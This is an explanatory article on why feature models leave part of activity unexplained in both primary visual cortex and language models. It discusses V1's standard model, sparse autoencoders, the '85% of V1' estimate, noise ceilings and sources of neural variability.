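# Why feature models leave part of visual cortex and of neural networks unexplained: rare features, noise, dense computation or the wrong unit

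## What does a feature model explain, and what is the residual?

Neuroscientists who study vision and computer scientists who study artificial neural networks often describe their systems as collections of features. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a neuron, or a direction in a network's activations, represents. Examples are an edge at a certain angle and a passage written in French. A feature model specifies a set of features and a rule for combining them, and reproduces part of the measured activity. The residual is the part it doesn't reproduce.

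Feature models of both visual cortex and neural networks leave residuals that better fitting has not yet removed, and researchers disagree about what these consist of. Network researchers sometimes call them "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses the term for the unexplained variance in a language model's activations.

### The standard model of a V1 neuron

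The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) judges knowledge of such an area by whether a model can predict a neuron's response to any stimulus, including natural scenes. Most V1 researchers start from a model with a few simple stages.

The model begins with a linear receptive field, a set of weights with one for each point of the image. It multiplies the light intensity at each point by that point's weight and adds up the products to get a single number, L. For a typical V1 cell, the positive and negative weights lie in long strips side by side, so an edge or bar at the right angle gives a large L, and the same pattern with light and dark exchanged gives a negative L. The model then replaces a negative L with zero, because firing rates cannot go below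 zero, and squares a positive L. This step is a pointwise nonlinearity, since its output depends only on L.

Last comes divisive normalization, which the neuroscientist David Heeger proposed for V1 in 1992. The model divides each neuron's squared output by the summed output of the neurons that cover the same part of the visual field. In a simple form, with [L]₊ standing for L when it is positive and zero otherwise, the response of neuron i is

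R_i = [L_i]₊² / (σ² + Σ_j [L_j]₊²),

where σ is a constant and the sum runs over the neighbouring neurons. This step accounts for two things that physiologists had observed and that the receptive field alone does not predict. If the contrast of an image doubles, every L doubles and every square quadruples. Once the sum is much larger than σ², the top and bottom of the fraction grow together and the response levels off. And a second pattern that gives the neuron no drive of its own can still drive its neighbours, in which case it raises only the bottom of the fraction and the response falls.

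The description so far fits simple cells. Complex cells respond to a bar whether it is light or dark. The usual model for them, called the energy model, squares the outputs of two receptive fields whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart and adds the results. Modellers usually treat the random part of the response separately. Many assume that spikes occur at random around the predicted rate, while *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons* (2019) adds a stage of "encoding noise" after normalization.

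According to *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021), convolutional neural networks with several layers predict V1 responses better than classical models such as the standard model, but it is hard to learn from their deeper layers what V1 is doing. Some of what the standard model misses must therefore be predictable from the image, though nobody can yet describe it. A feature model is attractive because each of its components has a description.

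### Activations as sparse sums of features

A language model is a network trained to predict text. For each word or piece of a word, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector, h. Each entry of h is an artificial neuron, and often a neuron does not stand for a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

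Their proposal is that the features are directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with individual neurons. On this hypothesis an activation vector is approximately a sum

h ≈ c + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

in which w_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is the strength of that feature on the present input, and c is a fixed offset. The sum is sparse, since nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input. A text about French cooking activates the features for French and for food, say, and leaves alone the ones for computer code.

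Sparsity matters because it would let a network represent more features than its activation vector has dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then have to overlap, so a readout along one direction also picks up some of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three features in a plane, whose directions have length 1 and are 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation vector h onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

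The reconstruction is wrong when features are active together. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is its own 1 plus −½ from the other, which gives ½. A reconstruction from these readings has the correct direction but half the correct length, so half of h ends up in the residual even though the model has all three feature directions right. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and h is the same as if none were active, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore causes little error only as long as the features seldom occur together.

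Nobody knows the directions in a trained network beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a model that tries to learn them from a large collection of activation vectors. It computes

z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c,

where σ is now a nonlinearity such as the rectifier. The first equation turns h into a long list of coefficients z. The second multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction, a column of D, and adds these up to give ĥ, the reconstruction of h. Each coefficient with its direction is a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary width. Shi and colleagues keep the word "latent" apart from "feature" for a good reason, namely that whether a latent matches anything the network uses is precisely what an investigator has to show.

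Training has two goals, reconstruction and sparsity. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, it minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a charge on active latents, and the number λ sets how heavy the charge is. The goals pull against each other, because every further active latent can improve the reconstruction and adds to the charge. Other designs keep the first term and enforce sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, retains the k largest coefficients on each input and sets the rest to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionary widths from 512 up to 131,072. They took no position on whether the network is in some deep sense composed of features or whether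 features are a convenient description after the fact.

The method has a precursor in vision science. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a model that describes natural images as sums of a few elements from a learned set, and the learned elements resembled the receptive fields of V1 simple cells. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) extended this to sets with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, as in a sparse autoencoder with a wide dictionary. Bricken and colleagues call their problem mathematically identical to dictionary learning, the general name for this kind of decomposition. They chose an autoencoder partly because the classic algorithms search iteratively for the best coefficients, which might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

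Olshausen and Field also suggested that sparse coding could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists find in simple cells, which are part of the residual that a linear model leaves. When elements overlap, a sparse code activates only those needed to represent the present image, so each element's activity depends on which others are available. A neuron in such a code would therefore deviate from the response that its linear receptive field predicts.

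### Measuring what is left over

For a single activation the residual is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, e = h − ĥ. To judge a model over many inputs, researchers compare the size of the residuals with how much the activations vary in the first place. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where both sums run over the inputs and h̄ is the mean activation. The explained variance is one minus this.

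Suppose a neuron fires 0, 5 and 10 spikes in response to three images, and a model predicts 1, 5 and 8. The residuals are −1, 0 and 2, and their squares sum to 5. The mean response is 5, so the deviations from the mean are −5, 0 and 5, and their squares sum to 50. The fraction of variance unexplained is therefore 5/50, or 0.10, and the model explains 90% of the variance. The calculation for an activation vector is the same, except that the squares are also summed over all its entries. This fraction measures only the size of the residual, not its cause. The model may have missed a feature in the third image, or the neuron may have happened to fire two extra spikes.

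Experimenters show the same images repeatedly to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the largest share of a neuron's response variance that any model using only the stimulus could explain. Carandini and colleagues grade V1 models by the percentage of this explainable variance they capture. If the ceiling in the example were 0.92, the model would already capture 98% of the explainable variance.

The formula is the same for cortex and for networks, but the tasks differ. A V1 model predicts a neuron's response from an image. Its residual combines the model's own errors with the effects of anything else that changes the response, such as activity elsewhere in the brain that the image does not determine. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs h from h itself, so its input contains all the information it needs. Without the sparsity constraint, it could reconstruct h exactly with twice as many latents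 as h has entries, using one latent for each entry's positive values and another for its negative values. Its residual is the part of h that it fails to reconstruct when only a few latents can be active.

An explained variance of 90% therefore means different things in the two fields. For a V1 neuron, it means that a model can calculate most of the variation in the response from the image alone. For a network, it means that a few directions per input are enough to reconstruct most of the activation, but researchers still have to find out which texts activate each latent. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and which Shi and colleagues also review, come somewhat closer to the V1 task because they predict the output of one part of a network from that part's input. But this input is also an internal state, several steps removed from the text.

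Part of the residual in both visual cortex and neural networks is fitting error. With limited recording time, an experimenter may miss some of the receptive fields that feed a complex cell. In a sparse autoencoder, the sparsity penalty shrinks the coefficients of active latents, so the reconstruction is too small even where the directions are correct.

### Four accounts of the residual

On the long-tail account, the residual consists of many features too rare for current methods to find. A latent that helps on one input in a hundred million barely lowers an autoencoder's training loss, and an experimenter who tests a cell with a few hundred images may never include the one that would reveal what it responds to.

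If the residual is noise, it carries no structure that the system uses. In cortex, the natural candidate is the variation in a neuron's response to repeated presentations of the same image. For networks, Engels and colleagues cite a speculation by Gao and colleagues that activations contain denser components that a sparse dictionary fits badly, such as Gaussian noise.

On the dense-computation account, the system uses the residual, but the relevant activity is spread over many components at once or depends nonlinearly on the input. In his contribution to the review by Carandini and colleagues, Olshausen suspects that V1 has a similar nonlinearity across the whole network, so that a description of one neuron would have to include others recorded at the same time.

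On the wrong-unit account, the system is not made up of the units the model assumes, so the model misdescribes even the part it explains. *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision* (2020) disputes the linear receptive field itself. A similar doubt arises in networks about features that lie along a curve. Shi and colleagues explain that a dictionary of single directions may cover such features only piece by piece.

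Rare features, noise and dense computation could each make up a share of the residual, and the open question is then how large each share is. The wrong-unit account is harder to treat as another share, because if it is correct for some part of the system, the variance already explained there also needs a new description.

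## How large is the unexplained part?

The best-known estimate for visual cortex is that as much as 85% of V1's function was still unexplained. Olshausen and Field argued this in a 2004 book chapter and again in a 2005 article, which Olshausen's *Publications* lists as the chapter's later version. They got this figure by multiplying two estimates. Physiologists had adequately sampled about 40% of the neurons in V1, and models of those neurons explained 30 to 40% of the variance in their responses. The product is 12 to 16% explained, which leaves 84 to 88% unexplained. A later set of slides by Olshausen, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, shows the same two estimates beside the total.

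### The two factors

The 40% is what remains after subtracting the neurons that experiments tend to miss. *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a lecture by Olshausen that accompanied the chapter, divides these into neurons whose spikes are too small for an electrode to pick up (5 to 10% of the population), neurons that do not respond to the experimenter's stimuli (another 5 to 10%), and neurons that fire too rarely to attract attention (50 to 60%). Olshausen allows for some overlap between the groups and calls 40% a generous estimate of what is left. If the groups were statistically independent, 32 to 45% of neurons would fall outside all three, so 40% is reasonable given the inputs.

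The size of the unexplained part then depends almost entirely on the neurons with low firing rates. Spikes use a lot of energy, and estimates of the brain's energy use imply that the average cortical neuron fires about once a second or less. Yet many published studies report rates well above that, even for background activity. An experimenter who advances a single electrode until it picks up a neuron's spikes will mostly find the active neurons.

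The lecture illustrates the size of this bias with an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which most neurons fire slowly and a few fire fast. If the mean rate is μ and experimenters miss every neuron that fires below a threshold rate θ, they record a fraction e^(−θ/μ) of the neurons, and the average rate of those neurons is μ + θ. With a true mean of 1 spike per second and a threshold of 0.9, they record 41% of the neurons and measure an average of 1.9, nearly twice the true value.

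In 2005 the evidence that V1 has so many quiet neurons was indirect. Researchers had found them elsewhere, including in the barrel cortex of rats and a song-control area in zebra finches. In his part of the review by Carandini and colleagues, Olshausen says that researchers find quiet neurons much more often when they use less biased methods, such as electrodes implanted for long periods, but he leaves open whether the same holds in V1.

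The second factor comes from recordings that David and colleagues published in 2004. They showed monkeys movies that imitated what a neuron's receptive field would encounter as the animal looked around a still photograph. Olshausen reports that two kinds of model, a weighted sum of pixels over space and time and a version that tolerates swapping light and dark, typically explained 30 to 40% of the response variance. But in the same review, Jack Gallant, whose group did this work, reports that the second model predicted about 20% of the total variance in that study, and that a related model in a later study predicted about 40% of the explainable variance. A second factor of 20% leaves 92% of V1 unexplained, and 40% leaves 84%. Some of the 92% would be noise, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

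### Five problems with the current view

Olshausen and Field trace the gap to five problems, including biased sampling of neurons and what they call ecological deviance, meaning that the models fail on natural scenes. Olshausen worries more about how the models fail than by how much. They usually predict too weak a response, but they also miss many events and predict others that do not happen. In the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the eye and V1, a linear model predicts nearly every event and mainly gets the size wrong, which a gain control can often correct. He doubts that a similar correction would work in V1.

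The stimuli are biased too. Experimenters have relied on spots, gratings and white noise, which are ideal for characterizing a linear system. In a nonlinear system, responses to these simple patterns may not predict responses to their combinations, and there are too many combinations to test. A patch of only 8 × 8 pixels with 64 grey levels has 2³⁸⁴ possible states, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Experimenters therefore have to assume which stimuli will reveal the important nonlinearities, and Olshausen and Field assume that natural scenes are the most likely to do so.

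Some theories are also biased, because journals favor tidy stories and investigators therefore tend to publish the cases in which a theory works. Olshausen suggests that the division into simple and complex cells may partly reflect how physiologists have tested and classified neurons. He also questions whether V1 cells detect edges, since filters modeled on them cannot find even the outline of an object in a photograph. He thinks V1 probably helps work out the three-dimensional surfaces in a scene, which would require information from higher areas.

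The remaining problem is that a V1 neuron's response depends on other cortical neurons and on context. According to anatomical work that Olshausen cites, less than 5% of the excitatory input to layer 4 of V1 comes from the LGN, even though layer 4 is the main target of LGN signals. Physiological studies attribute less than 35% of a V1 neuron's response to that input. Most of what drives the neuron comes from elsewhere in the cortex. The area around a stimulus also affects the response. Knierim and Van Essen (1992) measured 122 cells and found that adding a textured background reduced the response to a central bar by 34% on average.

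The 85% estimate does not include numbers for the stimuli, the theories or the effects of context. These affect whether the figure would fall if physiologists recorded more cells in the same way, and Olshausen and Field think it would not fall much.

### Is it legitimate to multiply them?

Write p for the share of neurons sampled, v for the average share of variance explained among them, and u for the share that the same models would explain among the neurons that were missed. The average over the whole population is

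pv + (1 − p)u.

Olshausen and Field's product is this expression with u set to zero. It fairly describes what anyone had demonstrated by 2005, because nobody had tested the models on unrecorded neurons. But it is a worst-case estimate of how far V1 departs from the standard model. If the missed neurons were as predictable as the recorded ones, the unexplained part would be 60 to 70%.

The product also gives every neuron the same weight. In the exponential distribution above, the slowest 60% of neurons produce only about 23% of the spikes. Weighting neurons by their spikes would raise the first factor from 40% to 77% and lower the unexplained part to about 70 or 75%, with u still at zero. The right weighting depends on what V1's quiet neurons contribute to vision, which we can't determine by counting cells.

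Köster and Olshausen (2013) took a step towards measuring u in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*. They inserted a probe with 32 recording sites through all the layers of V1 in anaesthetized cats, showed natural movies, and modelled the recordings without first searching for responsive cells. They scored predictions of spikes on single trials from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). A flexible nonlinear model scored higher than the linear one for 94 of 103 units, but most units stayed close to 0.5. They counted units scoring above 0.6, a threshold they call arbitrary, as visually responsive. By this measure, 62% of units were responsive in layer 4, 44% in layers 2 and 3, 29% in layer 5 and only 8% in layer 6. A physiologist who recorded mostly in layer 4 would therefore think the standard model worked much better than one who recorded in layer 6 would.

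So u looks low for the deep layers, but two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. Köster and Olshausen kept only units that fired more than once a second during the long movie, which excludes many of the quiet neurons that the 40% depends on. Part of the shortfall may come from drift, because the cortex's responsiveness changed over minutes, and about an hour separated the movie used to fit the models from the repeated clip used to estimate how predictable the responses were.

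### What the other contributors thought

The 2005 review's contributors disagree less about the numbers than about how to interpret them. David Tolhurst describes a simple cell in a ferret shown 500 still photographs. A purely linear model predicted the cell's responses with a correlation of 0.73, so it explained about 53% of the variance. This was the best-predicted cell in the study. Even so, Tolhurst sees little sign that nonlinear effects change the basic patterns that activate a simple cell, and he warns against mistaking the failure of an attractive linear model for a failure to understand visual cortex.

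Yang Dan reports that models fitted to complex cells in cats predicted the cells' preferred orientation to within 3.6° on average. For most cells, though, the models' accuracy in predicting responses to complex stimuli, including natural images, was far below the noise ceiling. She lists causes that would not require a new theory, such as too little data and known forms of adaptation that the model leaves out. Gallant likewise expects a better treatment of time to improve predictions substantially. His models of V4, an area further along the visual pathway, explained only about 10% of the explainable variance, and he writes that there "most of the knowable is still unknown".

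Standard models of complex cells account for about 35% of explainable variance, according to the joint conclusion. It also concedes that the field would remain open to Olshausen's criticisms until someone built a V1 model with most of the known nonlinear mechanisms and tested it on complex movies, which nobody seemed to have done. Later deep-network models make better predictions, but these provide little information about the neurons that the early recordings missed.

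### A survey of 60,000 mouse neurons

A survey can reduce the sampling problem by recording large numbers of neurons without choosing them one at a time. The Allen Institute used microscopes that show the activity of many cells at once to record nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of mice. The animals watched simple patterns, photographs and film clips. The Institute's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* reports that fewer than 10% of the neurons responded as the textbook model describes. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably to something, but in a more specialized way than the classic models predict. The other third did not respond reliably to any stimulus shown.

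That third amounts to roughly 30% of all the neurons, several times the 5 to 10% that Olshausen had allowed for unresponsive cells. Whether the animal was running or standing still explained only a small amount of the variability. On the question of sampling, the survey supports Olshausen and Field's suspicion that the textbook cells are a minority. The "more than 90%" figure is close to their 85% but cannot confirm it, because the survey sorted neurons into kinds, and a neuron of the textbook kind can still have most of its response variance unexplained. A neuron that responded to nothing in this experiment might respond to something the experimenters did not show. The classic model came from cats and primates, which see much more sharply at the centre of gaze than mice do, so the proportions may differ in those animals.

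### Figures for language models

Researchers have measured the unexplained part of language models in at least three ways, one of which is the share of activation variance that a sparse autoencoder fails to explain. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its sparse autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in activations at one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Increasing the dictionary width reduces the unexplained share. The figure covers only one layer, and a model can compute a great deal in the layers before and after it.

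The second figure, the replacement score, is calculated from an attribution graph. This is a diagram, for a given prompt, of which latents influence which others and, through them, the model's next word. Where the latents fail to reproduce the model's activity, the graph includes an error node for the difference. The score is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that avoid error nodes. In 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the output of several layers, and 0.37 with transcoders that treat each layer separately.

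Even a small share of error nodes lowers this score a lot, because a path counts as error-free only if none of its nodes is an error node. If each path passes through five nodes, and each node independently has a 10% chance of being an error node, then only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the paths are free of error, even though features account for 90% of the nodes. A score near 0.6 is therefore compatible with a fairly good description of each step.

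The third figure is a judgement by Anthropic's researchers, who said in 2025 that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, so the fraction could change with either choice. Unlike the other two figures, it covers whether a person who reads the graph understands what the model did.

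A good score doesn't guarantee this. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues used sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Shares of different things

Each of these figures is a fraction of a different whole.

| Figure | Share of what | What 100% would mean |
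|---|---|---|
| 30–40%, V1 models | variation in a sampled neuron's responses | the model predicts every change in the response |
| under 10%, mouse survey | neurons recorded | every neuron is of the textbook kind |
| at least 65%, Claude 3 Sonnet | variance of activations at one layer | the latents rebuild every activation exactly |
| 0.61, cross-layer transcoders | weighted paths from input to output | no path meets an error node |
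| about a quarter, attribution graphs | prompts the researchers tried | every graph satisfies its readers |

No formula converts one row into another. If a model explains 35% of the variance of each of ten neurons, all ten count as fitting at a threshold of 30%, and none do at 50%. The share of variance explained also doesn't determine the share of features found. If a layer of a network has two independent features, one producing 95% of the variance and the other 5%, a dictionary with only the first explains 95% of the variance but contains half the features, and the missing one could still decide the output.

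The unexplained fraction also depends on the readout used. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension. Suppose one raises the activation and the other lowers it by the same amount, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and the two are independent with equal variance. A linear readout of h can recover at most half the variance of either feature, because the other contributes equally to h. If the features seldom occur together, a rectifier applied to h recovers f₁ almost perfectly, and one applied to −h recovers f₂. Changing only the readout therefore reduces the unexplained share from half to nearly zero.

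The cortical figures also come from prediction and the network figures from reconstruction, so the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet and the 35% for V1 cannot show that researchers understand the language model better. Even within vision, Carandini and colleagues saw no meaningful way to compare models that different groups had tested with different stimuli, timescales and measures of success. Köster and Olshausen add that the variance explained in V1 depends strongly on the size of the time bins and the number of times the movie is repeated.

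Comparisons are safest when only the model changes. The nonlinear model did better on 94 of 103 cat units, and both models predicted the same spikes. Similarly, the rise from 0.37 to 0.61 shows that changing the transcoder alone can move a large share of the paths out of the residual.

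## How much of the unexplained activity in visual cortex is noise?

Even a perfect model that predicts V1 activity from the image alone would leave some of that activity unexplained, because a neuron rarely fires the same number of spikes when the same image appears twice.

### Splitting the variance

The usual method for estimating the noise ceiling comes from Sahani and Linden (2003), in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, and it applies equally to vision. An experimenter presents the same sequence of stimuli N times. The method treats the response on each trial as a signal, which is identical every time, plus noise that averages zero and is independent from one trial to the next. If S is the variance of the signal over the sequence and E is the variance of the noise, a single trial has variance S + E. Averaging the trials leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance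 by N, so the average response has variance S + E/N. The experimenter can measure both of these variances. Solving the two equations gives

S = (N·V_avg − V_single) / (N − 1),

where V_avg is the variance of the average response and V_single is the variance of a single trial, averaged over all the trials. The noise variance is then E = V_single − S.

Suppose a neuron's single-trial responses have a variance of 10, and its average response over 20 trials has a variance of 4.3. The signal variance is (20 × 4.3 − 10)/19 = 4, which leaves 6 for noise, so the noise ceiling is 4/10, or 40%. A model that captures 3 of the 4 units of signal variance explains 30% of the total variance but 75% of what a stimulus model could explain. Of the 7 units it leaves unexplained, 1 is a failure of the model and 6 are trial-to-trial variation. The same model explains 3/4.3, or 70%, of the variance in the 20-trial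 average, so a published percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which variance it refers to.

Several scores build on this estimate. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, recommend a normalized correlation coefficient,

CC_norm = Cov(y, ŷ) / √(S · Var(ŷ)),

where y is the average response and ŷ the prediction. Its square can be read as the share of explainable variance that the model explains. They prefer it to an older score that subtracts the variance of the prediction errors from the variance of the response and divides by S. The older score has no lower limit, so a few poor predictions that vary a lot can drag down the average for a whole population. In one set of 77 auditory neurons the average was 15%, and it rose to over 19% when Schoppe and colleagues set the negative values to zero.

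When each stimulus is shown only a few times, correcting for noise matters a lot, and some versions of the correction are wrong. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) simulated a neuron's responses to 362 stimuli, each shown four times, and compared them with a model that was exactly right. With moderate noise, the uncorrected squared correlation averaged 0.67, as if the model had missed a third of the variance, while their estimator averaged 1.00. In another simulation, where the true value was 0.5, one published correction averaged 1.04. They also found that up to about 40% of the neurons in some modern data sets were too noisy to be much use for judging any model.

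### The noise ceiling in V1

In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024), Cadena, Willeke and colleagues showed two awake macaques thousands of photographs for 120 milliseconds each, and repeated 75 of these 40 to 55 times. On average across 458 neurons in V1, the images accounted for 31% of the variance in spike counts (the explainable variance), and the other 69% was variation between presentations of the same image. Their best model, which used features from a deep network trained on a computer-vision task, captured 49.6% of the explainable variance, counting only the 342 neurons in which at least 15% of the variance was explainable.

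As a rough estimate from these numbers, trial-to-trial variation is about three quarters of the variance that even a good modern model leaves unexplained. Leaving out the least reliable neurons must raise the average ceiling from 31% to about 40%. The model then explains about 20% of the variance on single trials. Of the remaining 80%, about 60 points are trial-to-trial variation and 20 points are variation that the image determines but the model misses.

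Noise does not account for every difference in how well models do. In V4 the images explained 32% of the variance, almost the same as in V1, yet the best model captured only 12.5% of this. Other differences shrink after correcting for noise. In *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024) showed natural images 20 times to anaesthetized cats and found that complex cells responded less reliably than simple cells. Their model's performance on complex cells came closer to its performance on simple cells when measured against the noise ceiling.

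Correcting for noise can only change the second factor in the 85% estimate, the variance explained in recorded neurons. If only 50% of the variance in those neurons had been explainable, a model that explained 35% of the total would have captured 70% of the explainable part, and the estimate would fall from 86% to 72%. Even a perfect model of the recorded neurons would leave the unsampled 60% of neurons unexplained.

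### Noise relative to what?

The formula assigns all variability between repeats to E, whatever its cause. Sahani and Linden acknowledge that this variability may reflect meaningful changes in the animal's internal state, but they write that for someone modelling the relation between stimulus and response, "it must be treated as noise".

In the example above, suppose that 2 of the 6 units of noise variance come from changes in the animal's running speed. A model that knows both the image and the running speed could explain 6 of the 10 units, so its ceiling is 60%. The 40% ceiling is still correct for models that use only the image.

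The method can also count activity caused by an animal's movements as signal. If an animal flinches whenever a certain image appears, the activity caused by flinching repeats along with the image, so the formula treats it as part of the response to the image. The method also requires the response to stay the same over the repetitions, as *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* states for brain imaging. If a neuron's responses to an image change over an hour of recording, the formula counts some of that change as noise.

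We therefore need evidence about where the variation comes from before we can call all 60 points noise in the stronger sense, meaning activity with no structure that the brain uses.

### Reliable neurons with variable input

The neuron itself is one possible source of noise. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested this in slices of rat cortex. They blocked the synapses with drugs, so that a neuron's only input was the current they injected, and injected the same current 20 to 25 times.

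When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the number of spikes hardly changed from trial to trial, but their timing became less consistent, with the standard deviation rising from 0.62 milliseconds for the first spike to 31 milliseconds for the last. Mainen and Sejnowski then added rapid random fluctuations, similar to those that synapses produce in a living brain, and repeated the same fluctuations on every trial. The spikes then came at nearly the same moments each time. In the most reliable block of trials from each of ten cells, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation below 1 millisecond. Slower fluctuations made the timing less precise.

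The step from input current to spikes therefore adds little noise. Mainen and Sejnowski caution that they bypassed the synapses, where transmission may be unreliable. *Input synchrony and the irregular firing of cortical neurons* (1998) describes injecting artificial synaptic currents into neurons in slices. The neurons fired as irregularly as cortical neurons do in the waking brain when the currents imitated inputs arriving together, but not when they imitated many independent inputs. This suggests that much of a neuron's variability comes from coordinated activity in the cells that feed it.

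A neuron can also magnify a small variation. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, measured the membrane voltage of neurons during visual stimulation and found that it varied surprisingly little between trials. Firing rates varied much more, because a neuron fires only when its voltage passes a threshold. The threshold enlarges proportional differences without adding randomness. If firing depends on the part of the voltage above 10 units, voltages of 9, 11 and 12, which differ by about a third at most, produce firing rates of 0, 1 and 2.

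A network can produce variability without any random component. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2016), in *Inhibitory control of correlated intrinsic variability in cortical networks*, fitted a deterministic network of spiking neurons to recordings from rodents. The network generated fluctuations that were correlated across neurons. Someone who recorded only one of its cells could not tell these fluctuations from noise.

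### Changes in gain

If the variation comes from the surrounding network, many neurons should fluctuate together. Goris, Movshon and Simoncelli (2014), in *Partitioning neuronal variability*, built a model in which a neuron's firing rate is the product of a drive from the stimulus and a gain, a multiplier that changes from trial to trial. Spikes then occur at random around that rate, as in a Poisson process, in which the variance of the count equals its mean. If the mean count is μ and the gain has a mean of 1 and a variance of g, the variance of the spike count is

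μ + gμ².

The first term is the variance from random spiking, and the second is the variance from the gain. With g = 0.09, a neuron that fires 5 spikes on average has a variance of 5 + 2.25, so the gain produces about a third of it. If a better stimulus raises the mean to 50, the variance is 50 + 225, and the gain produces more than four fifths of it. With Poisson randomness alone, the variance would grow only as fast as the mean.

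Goris and colleagues fitted this model to neurons in the macaque LGN and three cortical areas, including V1. Fluctuations in gain accounted for a large part of the variability, were correlated over time and between neurons, and became stronger at each successive stage of the visual pathway. But they estimated the gain from the pattern of spike counts, which doesn't show what changed it. The model also treats the first term as pure chance, although Mainen and Sejnowski's result implies that someone who knew all the cell's inputs could predict at least some of it.

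Later models also explain much of the shared variability with a few common factors. In *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015) showed that a gain scaling all neurons' responses and an offset affecting each neuron to a different degree could explain most of the variability shared among neurons in visual cortex. This does not include variability specific to each neuron.

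Attention is one likely cause of the gain changes. In *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations*, Rabinowitz, Goris and colleagues (2015) recorded V4 in both hemispheres while monkeys judged a stimulus, and found four shared signals that modulated the neurons. The two strongest each acted on the task-relevant neurons of one hemisphere, and the relevant signal fluctuated less when the animal attended to the stimulus. In V1, *Attentional fluctuations induce shared variability in macaque primary visual cortex* compared trials on which one stimulus mattered with trials on which two did. Over periods of a second, shared variability was highest when both mattered, as one would expect if attention kept switching between them. The number and direction of microsaccades, small eye jumps during fixation, did not differ between the conditions, but these measures would miss a difference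 in slow eye drift.

A gain fluctuation might even be useful. *Targeted V1 comodulation supports task-adaptive sensory decisions* describes a shared signal in V1 that multiplies the responses of different neurons to different degrees. The hypothesis is that this signal marks the neurons informative for the current task, so that later stages can pick them out.

### Movements of the body and the eyes

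In the Allen Institute's mouse survey, running explained only a small amount of the variability, but running is a crude summary of what an animal is doing. In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) filmed the faces of mice while recording more than 10,000 neurons in visual cortex at once. Even without a changing stimulus, the neurons shared a pattern of activity with at least 100 dimensions, so describing it at any moment would take at least 100 numbers. The largest dimension followed arousal, and at least 16 others were related to visible facial movements. When images appeared, the activity representing them added to these fluctuations and lay mostly in different dimensions.

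Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, found the same in mice performing a task. They recorded the mice's movements with video and other sensors while imaging activity across the cortex, and compared how well task events and movements predicted that activity on single trials. Movements that the task did not require were the most important predictors. Some of these occurred at irregular times and accounted for fluctuations that researchers would normally call noise. Others recurred at the same point in each trial, so averaging over trials would have made their effects look like effects of the task, as in the flinching problem.

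Both studies show that movement predicts the activity, so it should not be counted as unpredictable, but they do not show that visual cortex uses the information. Much of the behaviour-related activity is also still unexplained, because most of the 100 dimensions had no identified counterpart in the animal's visible behaviour.

Eye movements raise a different problem because they change the stimulus itself. When an animal fixates a point, its eyes still move by around a tenth of a degree, which is about the accuracy of standard eye trackers. Receptive fields in V1 are small and move with the eye, so a neuron can receive different parts of the same image on two presentations. Even anaesthesia and paralysis do not keep the eyes completely still.

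McFarland, Cumming and Butts (2016), in *Variability and Correlations in Primary Visual Cortical Neurons Driven by Fixational Eye Movements*, measured the effect of these movements in awake monkeys. They used a model of the recorded neurons to infer eye position more precisely than an eye tracker could, then compared responses on pairs of trials according to how close the eye positions were. The neurons responded much more similarly when the eyes were in nearly the same position. Standard estimates that ignored eye position typically missed more than half of the variance produced by the stimulus.

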